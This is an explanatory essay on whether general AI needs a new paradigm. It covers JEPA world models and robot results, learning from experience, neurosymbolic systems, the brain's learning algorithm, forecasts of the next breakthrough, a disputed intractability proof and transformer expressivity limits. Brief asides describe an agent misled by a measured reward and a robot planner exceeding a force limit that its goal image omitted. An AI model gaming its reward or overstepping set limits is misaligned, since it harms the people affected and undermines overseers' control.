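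Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, has often said that language models lack even a cat's grasp of the physical world. A cat can judge before jumping whether it will reach a shelf. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”*, 2026).

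### What robots could do in 2026

Robots built on language models have become useful in some factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The system still failed one time in 25, even though production lines are among the most predictable physical environments.

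Robots do much worse at household tasks. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists results for five robot controllers in a simulated kitchen. When the task was to put a potato in a microwave and close the door, the best controller succeeded half the time. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), two systems controlling a real arm each picked up a banana in about half of ten attempts. When the task was to take a peach from a shelf, two of the three systems tested drove the arm into the shelf, and the third went around it but still failed.

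Moravec's paradox still describes AI well. In the same year that language models settled conjectures by Erdős, robots often failed at things a small child can do. LeCun's explanation is that the models lack an understanding of the physical world, but this is harder to establish because there are at least two other explanations.

One is a shortage of data. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) combined 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, for a total of 6,692 hours of recorded actions. A toddler who is awake for 12 hours a day reaches that total at about 18 months. Optimists can argue that robots need a source of data comparable to the internet, which would be expensive to build but would not require a new idea. Pessimists can reply that the toddler has learned far more from the same number of hours.

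The other is a shortage of senses. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared two planners that had to lift an object at least 10 cm without pressing harder than 8 newtons. The planner trained only on video succeeded in 27 of 50 scenes, and the one also trained on touch data succeeded in 43. Cats and children can feel what they touch, so some of their apparent advantage in understanding physics may come from having better information.

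### Predicting abstract states

LeCun argues that current systems predict the wrong thing. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right. A network trained to predict every pixel with the least squared error will draw a half-transparent leaf in both places, which never happens. A language model avoids this by giving every possible token a probability, but a video frame has far too many possible versions to list. LeCun proposes that the network predict a summary of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details.

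His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder *E* turns what is visible, *x*, into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor *P* then tries to predict the representation of a hidden part, *y*. Training reduces the difference

|*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*′(*y*)|,

where *E*′ is a second copy of the encoder. The obvious danger is that the encoder could bring this difference to zero by giving every scene the same representation, which would be useless. To prevent this, training adjusts *E* directly but lets *E*′ follow only slowly, as a running average of *E*'s recent weights.

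In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. This network predicted how the encoder's representation of the video would change after each movement of the arm, so it served as a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of actions.

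To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation is a single number, the gripper's position along a table, which is now 4 and should be 10. The planner tests movements of −3, +2 and +5 in the world model, which predicts positions of 1, 6 and 9. The last is closest to 10, so the planner tests more movements close to +5 and keeps narrowing the search. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and planning starts again.

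Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. Their JEPA system picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of 20 attempts, compared with 15% for Octo, a system trained to imitate recorded robot movements. In one of the laboratories, they also compared it with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never completed the cup task, while the JEPA system took 16 seconds and succeeded in 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that predicting summaries is more practical for planning than predicting pictures.

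But the system needed a good deal of help. For picking and placing, it received two pictures of intermediate stages as well as one of the final stage. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The system grasped a box in only 25% of attempts but picked up and placed one in 65%, even though the second task includes a grasp. None of these percentages is precise, because there were so few attempts at each task.

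RoboJEPA, which Zholus and colleagues at Meta presented in October 2026, is the largest test of the approach so far. Its biggest version has 8 billion weights in the predictor and receives only one picture, which shows the final result. The table compares its performance on a real robot arm with that of two vision-language-action models, which build on language models and take written instructions.

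| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the two kinds of system are not directly comparable. Picking up and placing an object requires lifting it, so π0.5 was evidently able to lift things. The researchers suspect that it failed the lifting task because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. That is a failure to connect a word with an action, which LeCun could reasonably call a lack of understanding, but the table doesn't show that π0.5 knows less about physics. The systems based on language models did better on the hardest task.

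RoboJEPA also shows that LeCun's programme depends on scaling. Moving the arm to a given position began to work at about 10^20 FLOP of training, getting round an obstacle at about 10^21, and pushing an object towards a target only at about 10^22. The prediction error followed the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*),

where *C* is the training compute and *E* is now the error that remains however much compute the developer uses. With the constants that Zholus and colleagues fitted to their smaller models, *E* is 0.218 on the real-robot data. The removable part of the error falls from roughly 0.07 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.02 at 10^22 and 0.005 at 10^23. The largest model trained with nearly 10^23, so it had almost reached the limit of what this method could learn from these data, even though it used only about a two-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Training the models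 to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered the limit itself. Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to require more data, and more varied data.

Other groups use JEPA as one component of a larger system. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a vision-language-action model and raised its success rate by 7.4% on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO. *JEPA Dots* (2026) reached 84.9% on LIBERO with only about 39 million weights, including a small language model that reads the instructions. A simpler system that connected a ready-made JEPA encoder to a network that generates movements reached about 69%, and a larger encoder barely helped. These results suggest that JEPA and language models may be complementary.

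LeCun also thinks the approach can represent what text is about better than language models do. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that in October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed that a small model represents the world better than a language model 660 times as large. The paper behind the claim appears to be *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAS* (2026), which measures how far text models and image models agree on which things are alike. A JEPA trained on text scored 0.037 higher on this measure than a network trained on the same text to predict the next token. Established language models scored between about 0.09 and 0.21, and the JEPA roughly matched one of them, Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

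That is impressive for its size, but the advantage depended on the choice of "views", the different versions of the same thing that a JEPA learns to predict from each other. With a poor choice, the JEPA scored lower than next-token prediction. Agreement with an image model is also very different from ability, because a model could identify perfectly which scenes are alike and still be unable to answer a question about any of them.

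LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and that he gave no product plans or timetable. The largest published results in LeCun's programme therefore still come from Meta.

LeCun also claims that such systems will be easier to control. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he said that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". But the goal a robot receives is a picture, which omits some information. For example, it shows little of how hard a gripper is squeezing. In one of Touch-JEPA's tests, the planner trained only on video pressed with a force of 8.9 newtons, above the limit of 8.

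A university in Abu Dhabi released a rival design, PAN 2, in November 2026. PAN 2 also predicts an abstract internal state, but then turns that state back into video so people can compare the prediction with what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

All of these systems are deep networks trained by gradient descent on accelerators. LeCun is therefore a pessimist of type (c), who expects the missing idea to be found within deep learning. If others are right to combine JEPA with language models, his programme may be closer to the incremental work of reading (b) than this classification suggests.

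### Learning from an agent's own experience

Transformer describes LeCun's plan as two separable bets, one on world models and one on reinforcement learning. Rich Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, mainly emphasize reinforcement learning. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a system that learns from human data will struggle to go far beyond what people already know. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience instead.

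Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn from one long stream of its own experience rather than from separate short conversations. It would act in the world, plan with its own model of what its actions will do, and get its rewards from the consequences it observes. For example, a human rater may now read a cake recipe and guess whether the cake would be good, whereas their agent would learn from how the cake tasted after somebody baked it.

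The basic learning rule dates from the 1980s, when Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, which corrects an early estimate by comparing it with a later one. The Atari agent did this when it revised the value of moving left. *Transformer* points out that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning is part of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the rest of the brain learns in the same way.

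AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, is one of Silver and Sutton's main examples of learning from experience. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using the proof checker Lean to check the results. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

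*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar, Silver and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is more relevant to the search for a missing idea. In it, a network learned the rule that other agents use to update themselves, so no one had to design one by hand. This rule outperformed human-designed ones on the standard collection of Atari games and also worked well in environments not used in its development. It is a small example of learning from experience replacing work that used to need a researcher's insight, though so far only in games and simulations.

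Lifelong learning also needs a network that stays able to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that ordinary networks gradually lose this ability. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. This problem is separate from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Regularly resetting a very small share of the least useful units largely solved the loss of plasticity, which gives some support to the hope that modest changes can repair deep learning.

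The main weakness of the programme is that real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect. An agent can attempt 100 million proofs, but baking 100 million cakes for it to learn from would be impractical. Measured rewards can also mislead, since an agent rewarded for lowering a patient's blood pressure might lower it too far. Nobody has yet shown an agent that learned language, or anything similarly broad, without human data.

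Developers of language models have already adopted the easier half of the programme by rewarding answers that a program can check. Silver and Sutton's version is compatible with reading (b) where it extends that work. Sutton also rejects imitation as the starting point, so his position fits reading (c). Neither Silver nor Sutton proposes giving up neural networks or accelerators.

### Joining networks to explicit rules

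Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks can extend a rule beyond their training examples. He favors neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is one of the clearest successes. A symbolic program works out everything that follows from the facts of a geometry problem. If it finds no proof, a language model suggests adding something to the diagram, and the symbolic program tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the language model might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. A line from the midpoint to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two triangles with the same three side lengths, so the angles must match.

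AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, while the best earlier program solved ten and an average gold medallist would solve about 26. It uses a neural network to suggest useful constructions, because its symbolic program has no way to choose among the endlessly many points it could add. The symbolic program does the deduction, because it never makes an invalid step and the network may reason badly.

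It worked because people had already written down the rules of geometry. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for tidying a kitchen or comforting a friend, and earlier attempts to write such lists produced the brittle expert systems of the 1980s. The symbolic part may also have been needed only temporarily. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the same olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Marcus can reply that the most trustworthy mathematical results of 2026 are the ones checked by Lean, which is a fully symbolic program. But there the network finds the proof and the symbolic program only checks it, a smaller role for symbolic methods than Marcus had in mind.

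Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that progress towards AGI is limited by theory rather than by data or scale. The design of a language model fixes a set of possible models, one for each setting of the weights, and training only chooses among them. Thomas compares this to a pocket calculator, which can produce many answers but can never acquire a new operation. He wants something other than a trained network because he thinks a general intelligence must be able to propose new variables and mechanisms, and so enlarge the set of hypotheses it can consider.

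This is close to Kriuk's complaint that networks cannot change their own structure, and the same reply applies, because a fixed network can write new programs. The agents that played the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing and revising simulations of them were, in effect, adding and removing mechanisms while their weights stayed the same. Thomas fairly counts external memory and extra modules as changes that engineers make from outside, but in that case engineers may already have made the change he asks for. He offers definitions and principles on which somebody might build a theory of general intelligence, and does not claim to have one himself.

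Neurosymbolic systems usually fall under reading (d), because they depend on explicit symbols that don't come from training. But most of them still use a neural network for perception or guessing, so accelerators and gradient descent remain part of the foundation.

### The brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects the missing idea to be the algorithm the brain uses to learn. He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating people who had already worked things out. He thinks a good replacement could work things out from scratch, as humans did when they invented language and science.

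In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns over a lifetime. Genes largely specify the smaller part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity, which act as rewards for the learning part. On this account, the brain is a reinforcement learner with a world model, somewhat like the agents that LeCun and Sutton want, but with a much better learning algorithm.

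Byrnes suspects that this algorithm is fairly simple because different areas of the cortex look similar under a microscope, whether they handle sight, language or planning. Experiments on newborn ferrets support him. When neuroscientists redirected signals from the eyes to the area that normally processes sound, that area developed some of the organisation of the visual cortex. If one learning method can handle any kind of input, researchers may need to find only that one.

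The anatomy is consistent with other conclusions, because two areas can look alike and still differ in their connections or in how fast they learn. The genes may specify many such details. If so, finding the algorithm might mean finding dozens of adjustments, which would be more like ordinary incremental research. Byrnes's programme also can't be judged on performance. He is a safety researcher trying to work out how to make such a system safe before anybody builds one, so he has produced arguments about the brain but no robot or benchmark score.

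Byrnes's idea would belong under (c), as a new idea inside deep learning, if the brain's algorithm turns out to resemble gradient descent in a deep network. If the algorithm is a different kind of learning, the idea would belong under (d), though Byrnes expects the algorithm to run easily on existing chips.

### How long a new paradigm might take

The four programmes mostly reject language models rather than deep learning as a whole. The writer Scott Alexander argues that this distinction matters for forecasts of general intelligence. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he replies to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows.

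Alexander lists the discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. He treats them as branches of an evolutionary tree and asks how far back AGI would have to branch off. He argues that AGI will very likely be a neural network, because the brain is one. LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with the Transformer, so the missing idea might be about as big an advance as the Transformer was.

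To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed without an advance as large as the Transformer, so he expects another nine. The rule corresponds to a simple formula. If *T* years have passed already, the chance of waiting more than *t* years longer is

*T*/(*T* + *t*).

The chance of waiting longer than *t* is 50% when *t* equals *T* and 75% when *t* is a third of *T*, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. The table applies the formula to other sizes of advance on Alexander's list.

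| If the missing idea is as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

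Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the middle two rows. The last column follows from the same rule and is much less alarming, because it leaves a one-in-four chance that an advance as large as the Transformer takes more than 27 years. The choice of row affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. That choice depends on how large the missing idea is, which optimists and pessimists disagree about.

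His list offers a rough test of the rule. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after networks with several layers, would have expected a 50% chance of the next advance by 1985. It came in 2010, and under the rule a wait that long had a 21% chance. In 2016, six years after modern deep learning, the chance of another advance within a year was only 14% under the rule, yet one came. Neither result refutes the rule, but a rule that allows for both a one-year wait and a 34-year wait is very hard to refute, and six dates are too few to check it properly.

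The dates also depend on what Alexander chose to include. He leaves out backpropagation, which became popular in 1986 and would split his longest gap, 43 years, into gaps of 19 and 24 years. He picked the items by looking back from today's language models, so the list includes the steps that led to them and omits ideas that once seemed just as important, such as expert systems. And if AGI needs two more ideas instead of one, and each has an independent 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

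Alexander thinks the wait is likely to be shorter than the rule suggests. Easy discoveries run out, but the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems may soon add to it. He also expects a new idea to produce results quickly. The Transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and now they have the chips. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have.

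These are good reasons not to find "it needs a new paradigm" reassuring. But large companies have had at least one of those alternatives for years. LeCun proposed his architecture in 2022, and in late 2026 the largest version lifted an object in half its attempts. Few companies have invested much money in such alternatives, which might explain the slow progress. Alexander himself says companies won't take that risk while language models keep improving.

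Data may also be harder to get than chips. Transformers could be scaled up quickly because the internet already held plenty of text to train them on. RoboJEPA had nearly exhausted its 23 datasets with a small fraction of the compute that a language model uses, so a company that found the right way to learn about the physical world might still need years to collect enough experience to train on.

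## A claimed proof that learning cannot reach human-like intelligence

Companies can collect more training data, given time and money, but some pessimists claim that no feasible amount of data or hardware would be enough. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most formal version of this claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they say they have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The Dutch trade magazine Computable described this in terms of hardware, saying there will never be enough computing power to reach artificial general intelligence by machine learning.

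Unlike Penrose, van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle but that nobody could find the right program in a realistic amount of time.

### What "intractable" means

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*³. Suppose a lock has *n* switches, and only one setting opens it and there are no clues to which. A machine may have to try all 2^*n* settings. If it tries 10^15 per second, it needs about a second for 50 switches but 40 million years for 100. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more switches in the same time. By contrast, a task that takes *n*³ steps needs only a million when *n* is 100.

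For most problems like the lock, nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible. Computer scientists instead show that a problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. A fast method for solving any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, like most results of its kind, assumes they are right.

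### The learning problem

van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real one. The engineer can draw error-free examples from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including those nobody has invented yet.

Situations are strings of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, such that

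Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the score for guessing. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, guessing scores 25%. The margin ε(*n*) must be at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 1, a score of 25.01% is enough. The method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success meets a lower bound of the same form.

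### The proof, step by step

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect.** Some fast program of size at most *k* gets every label right.
- **Chance.** No program of size at most *k* is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)) of the time, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 10,000 and δ = 0.5, the excess over one half is about 10^-30.

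The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody has a fast method for the engineer's problem. Take any instance of the puzzle, treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run the method to get a program, then test the program on fresh examples.
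3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If the method works one time in ten, 50 runs will include at least one success with a probability of 99.5%.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect", because in the other case no program of that size could do so. If it doesn't, answer "chance".

All these steps are fast, so a fast method for the engineer's problem would also solve the puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle is NP-hard, such a method can exist only if every NP problem has a fast method, possibly one that makes random choices.

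The theorem shows that no single fast method can learn from every distribution that a fast program could generate. For any such method, there is some distribution for which a short, perfect program exists, but the method fails to find even a slightly useful one. The theorem does not show that human behaviour is such a distribution.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude much more than this. They hold that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that errs in exponentially many situations, and that the same applies to separate abilities such as language or perception. When systems seem human-like, they say, the tests were not rigorous enough.

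### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak point of the proof is *D*, which stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but for whatever the puzzle supplies when they prove the theorem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that their appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle, in which case the proof does not reach a contradiction.

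Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and every step still goes through. The proof would then show that nobody can train a network to label those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. Children are another problem for the proof, because they learn to behave like people partly by observing people. They inherit a great deal of structure, but the theorem makes no exception for learners that do.

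Guerzhoy argues that both the data and the learner have structure that the proof ignores. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning system also has inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some kinds of rule over others. Convolution in vision networks, for example, makes natural images easier to learn. No bias is better than another when averaged over all imaginable problems, but a bias can be very good for the problems people face.

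van Rooij and colleagues had argued that the engineer's ideal conditions make their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But they made the task harder in one respect by requiring success on every distribution. Guerzhoy therefore denies that the result is a bound at all.

The authors do not appear to have published a detailed answer. According to Guerzhoy, they consider it important that a fast program must be able to generate the examples, so *D* is not completely arbitrary. This condition excludes very little, because a fast program can generate nonsense that no person would say, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it.

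Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can do such scrambling with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out essential information, such as a secret key, the failure is uninteresting, because no human observer could predict the coded message either, and we don't consider the observer less intelligent for that.

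Language models also seem to meet the theorem's very low standard on at least one kind of human behaviour. By the scaling formula in an earlier section, DeepMind's Chinchilla gave the next token of human text a typical probability of about 14%, whereas picking at random from tens of thousands of tokens would give less than 0.01%. van Rooij and colleagues can answer that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success at one size doesn't refute it. That is true, but it also means the theorem doesn't establish whether the difficulty begins before or after the complexity of ordinary human life.

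Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. His objection is that the theorem leaves the matter open.

### Hard in the worst case, easy on the inputs that occur

Suppose a firm wants to divide 100 parcels between two lorries so that both carry exactly the same weight. There are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide them, and the general problem is NP-hard. But if every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms up to 20, the total is at most 2,000 kg. The firm can go through the parcels one at a time, keeping a list of the possible total weights on the first lorry. The list never has more than 2,001 entries, so the job takes about 200,000 steps. The difficult cases need weights with dozens of digits, which real parcels do not have.

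Even the puzzle behind the theorem is partly easy. In Hirahara's "perfect" case, the hidden rule outputs 1 when certain bits of the string add up to an odd number. With three-bit strings, the example 100 → 1 shows that the first bit counts. Then 110 → 1 shows that the second doesn't, and 011 → 1 shows that the third does. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, can find which of 1,000 bits count from about 1,000 suitable examples. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits is easy, and that the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program could express it.

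The theorem therefore relies heavily on the size limit *K*. A learner that could use a program slightly longer than *n* bits would do perfectly well on these "perfect" cases. Van Rooij and colleagues describe *K* as memory, and the engineer can buy more memory, so better hardware would help here.

This doesn't make learning easy in general. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, there are rules that no fast learner can learn, however long a program it may produce. But proving the same from NP-hardness alone has been a central challenge for decades, according to Hirahara and Nanashima's *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*.

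Theorists also have not proved that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are hard on average. They call a hypothetical world in which the problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average "Heuristica". *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP* (Watson, 2010) shows why Heuristica is difficult to rule out. It constructs an imaginary setting in which programs can consult an outside source of answers, and shows that one standard way of linking the two kinds of hardness fails there. A proof that used this link would have to rely on something that does not hold in every such setting.

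### Arguments from complexity and structure

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also argue that general AI is mathematically impossible, but their reason is that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, especially in environments where past data poorly represent the future. They attribute rising benchmark scores partly to faulty tests and to training data that contain the answers.

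Contamination cannot explain a proof of a previously unproved conjecture, though it is a good objection to many benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is also incomplete, because a machine can match or exceed a person's ability without predicting what that person will do. For example, chess programs beat grandmasters even though they often fail to predict the grandmasters' next moves.

Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence at any scale because they only approximate fixed functions. The argument is conceptual and, like Kriuk's and Thomas's, faces the difficulty that a network with fixed weights can still write and revise programs.

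### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The Transformer has a proved limit, which comes from the same design that suits parallel chips. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes the results to the next layer. A network with 80 layers therefore goes through 80 stages before it produces a token, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that in one pass such a network can compute only what a fixed-depth circuit of simple counting gates can. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, no circuit of this kind can take a list of swaps among five cups and work out where each cup ends up, for lists of every length.

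In practice, the limit may be generous. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering a million swaps in 20 rounds. But for some tasks, such as following an arbitrary computer program, the number of rounds needed seems to grow roughly with the number of steps, so 80 layers would soon be too few.

Writing out intermediate steps changes this. If the model writes down the positions of the cups after every swap and uses that record, each new step is easy. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that a slightly modified transformer can track the cups through a list of swaps of any length if the number of steps it writes can grow in proportion to the length of the list. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that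 count as tractable.

So pessimists were right that a model answering in a single pass lacks something that more data cannot supply, and adding weights helps only if some of them go into more layers. The remedy was to let the model write more before answering, and developers now train models to do this. But the model must produce these steps one after another, so it cannot spread them across a parallel chip as it does when reading a text. The older LSTM can track the cups as it reads, but it must also read one step at a time, which makes it slower to train on such chips.

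These results do not show that language models can become generally intelligent. They prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may never find them. They also concern problems with a definite answer, so they give no evidence about whether a model can retain what it learns while working or choose a worthwhile question.

### What the mathematics has settled

Mathematicians have shown, under standard assumptions, that no fast learner succeeds on every problem, so any successful learner must suit the world it learns from. Optimists and pessimists can both accept this. The result is a reason to take Sutskever's question seriously, since people may have much better inductive biases than current networks. It does not establish how large any such difference is or whether more data can make up for it.

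van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved general AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. Optimists have no theorem of their own to put in place of the one he criticises. The best-known candidates, the universal approximation theorems, say that a large enough network can come close to any function of a certain broad kind, but they don't say how much data or computation it takes to find that network.

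Even a sound proof that learning cannot produce human-like behaviour would not show that it cannot produce general intelligence, which does not require a machine to act as people do. Developers already reward models for correct answers that no person has given. A proof about general intelligence would have to show that the tasks themselves have a property that prevents any feasible learner, whatever its inductive bias, from learning them, and nobody has yet found such a property.
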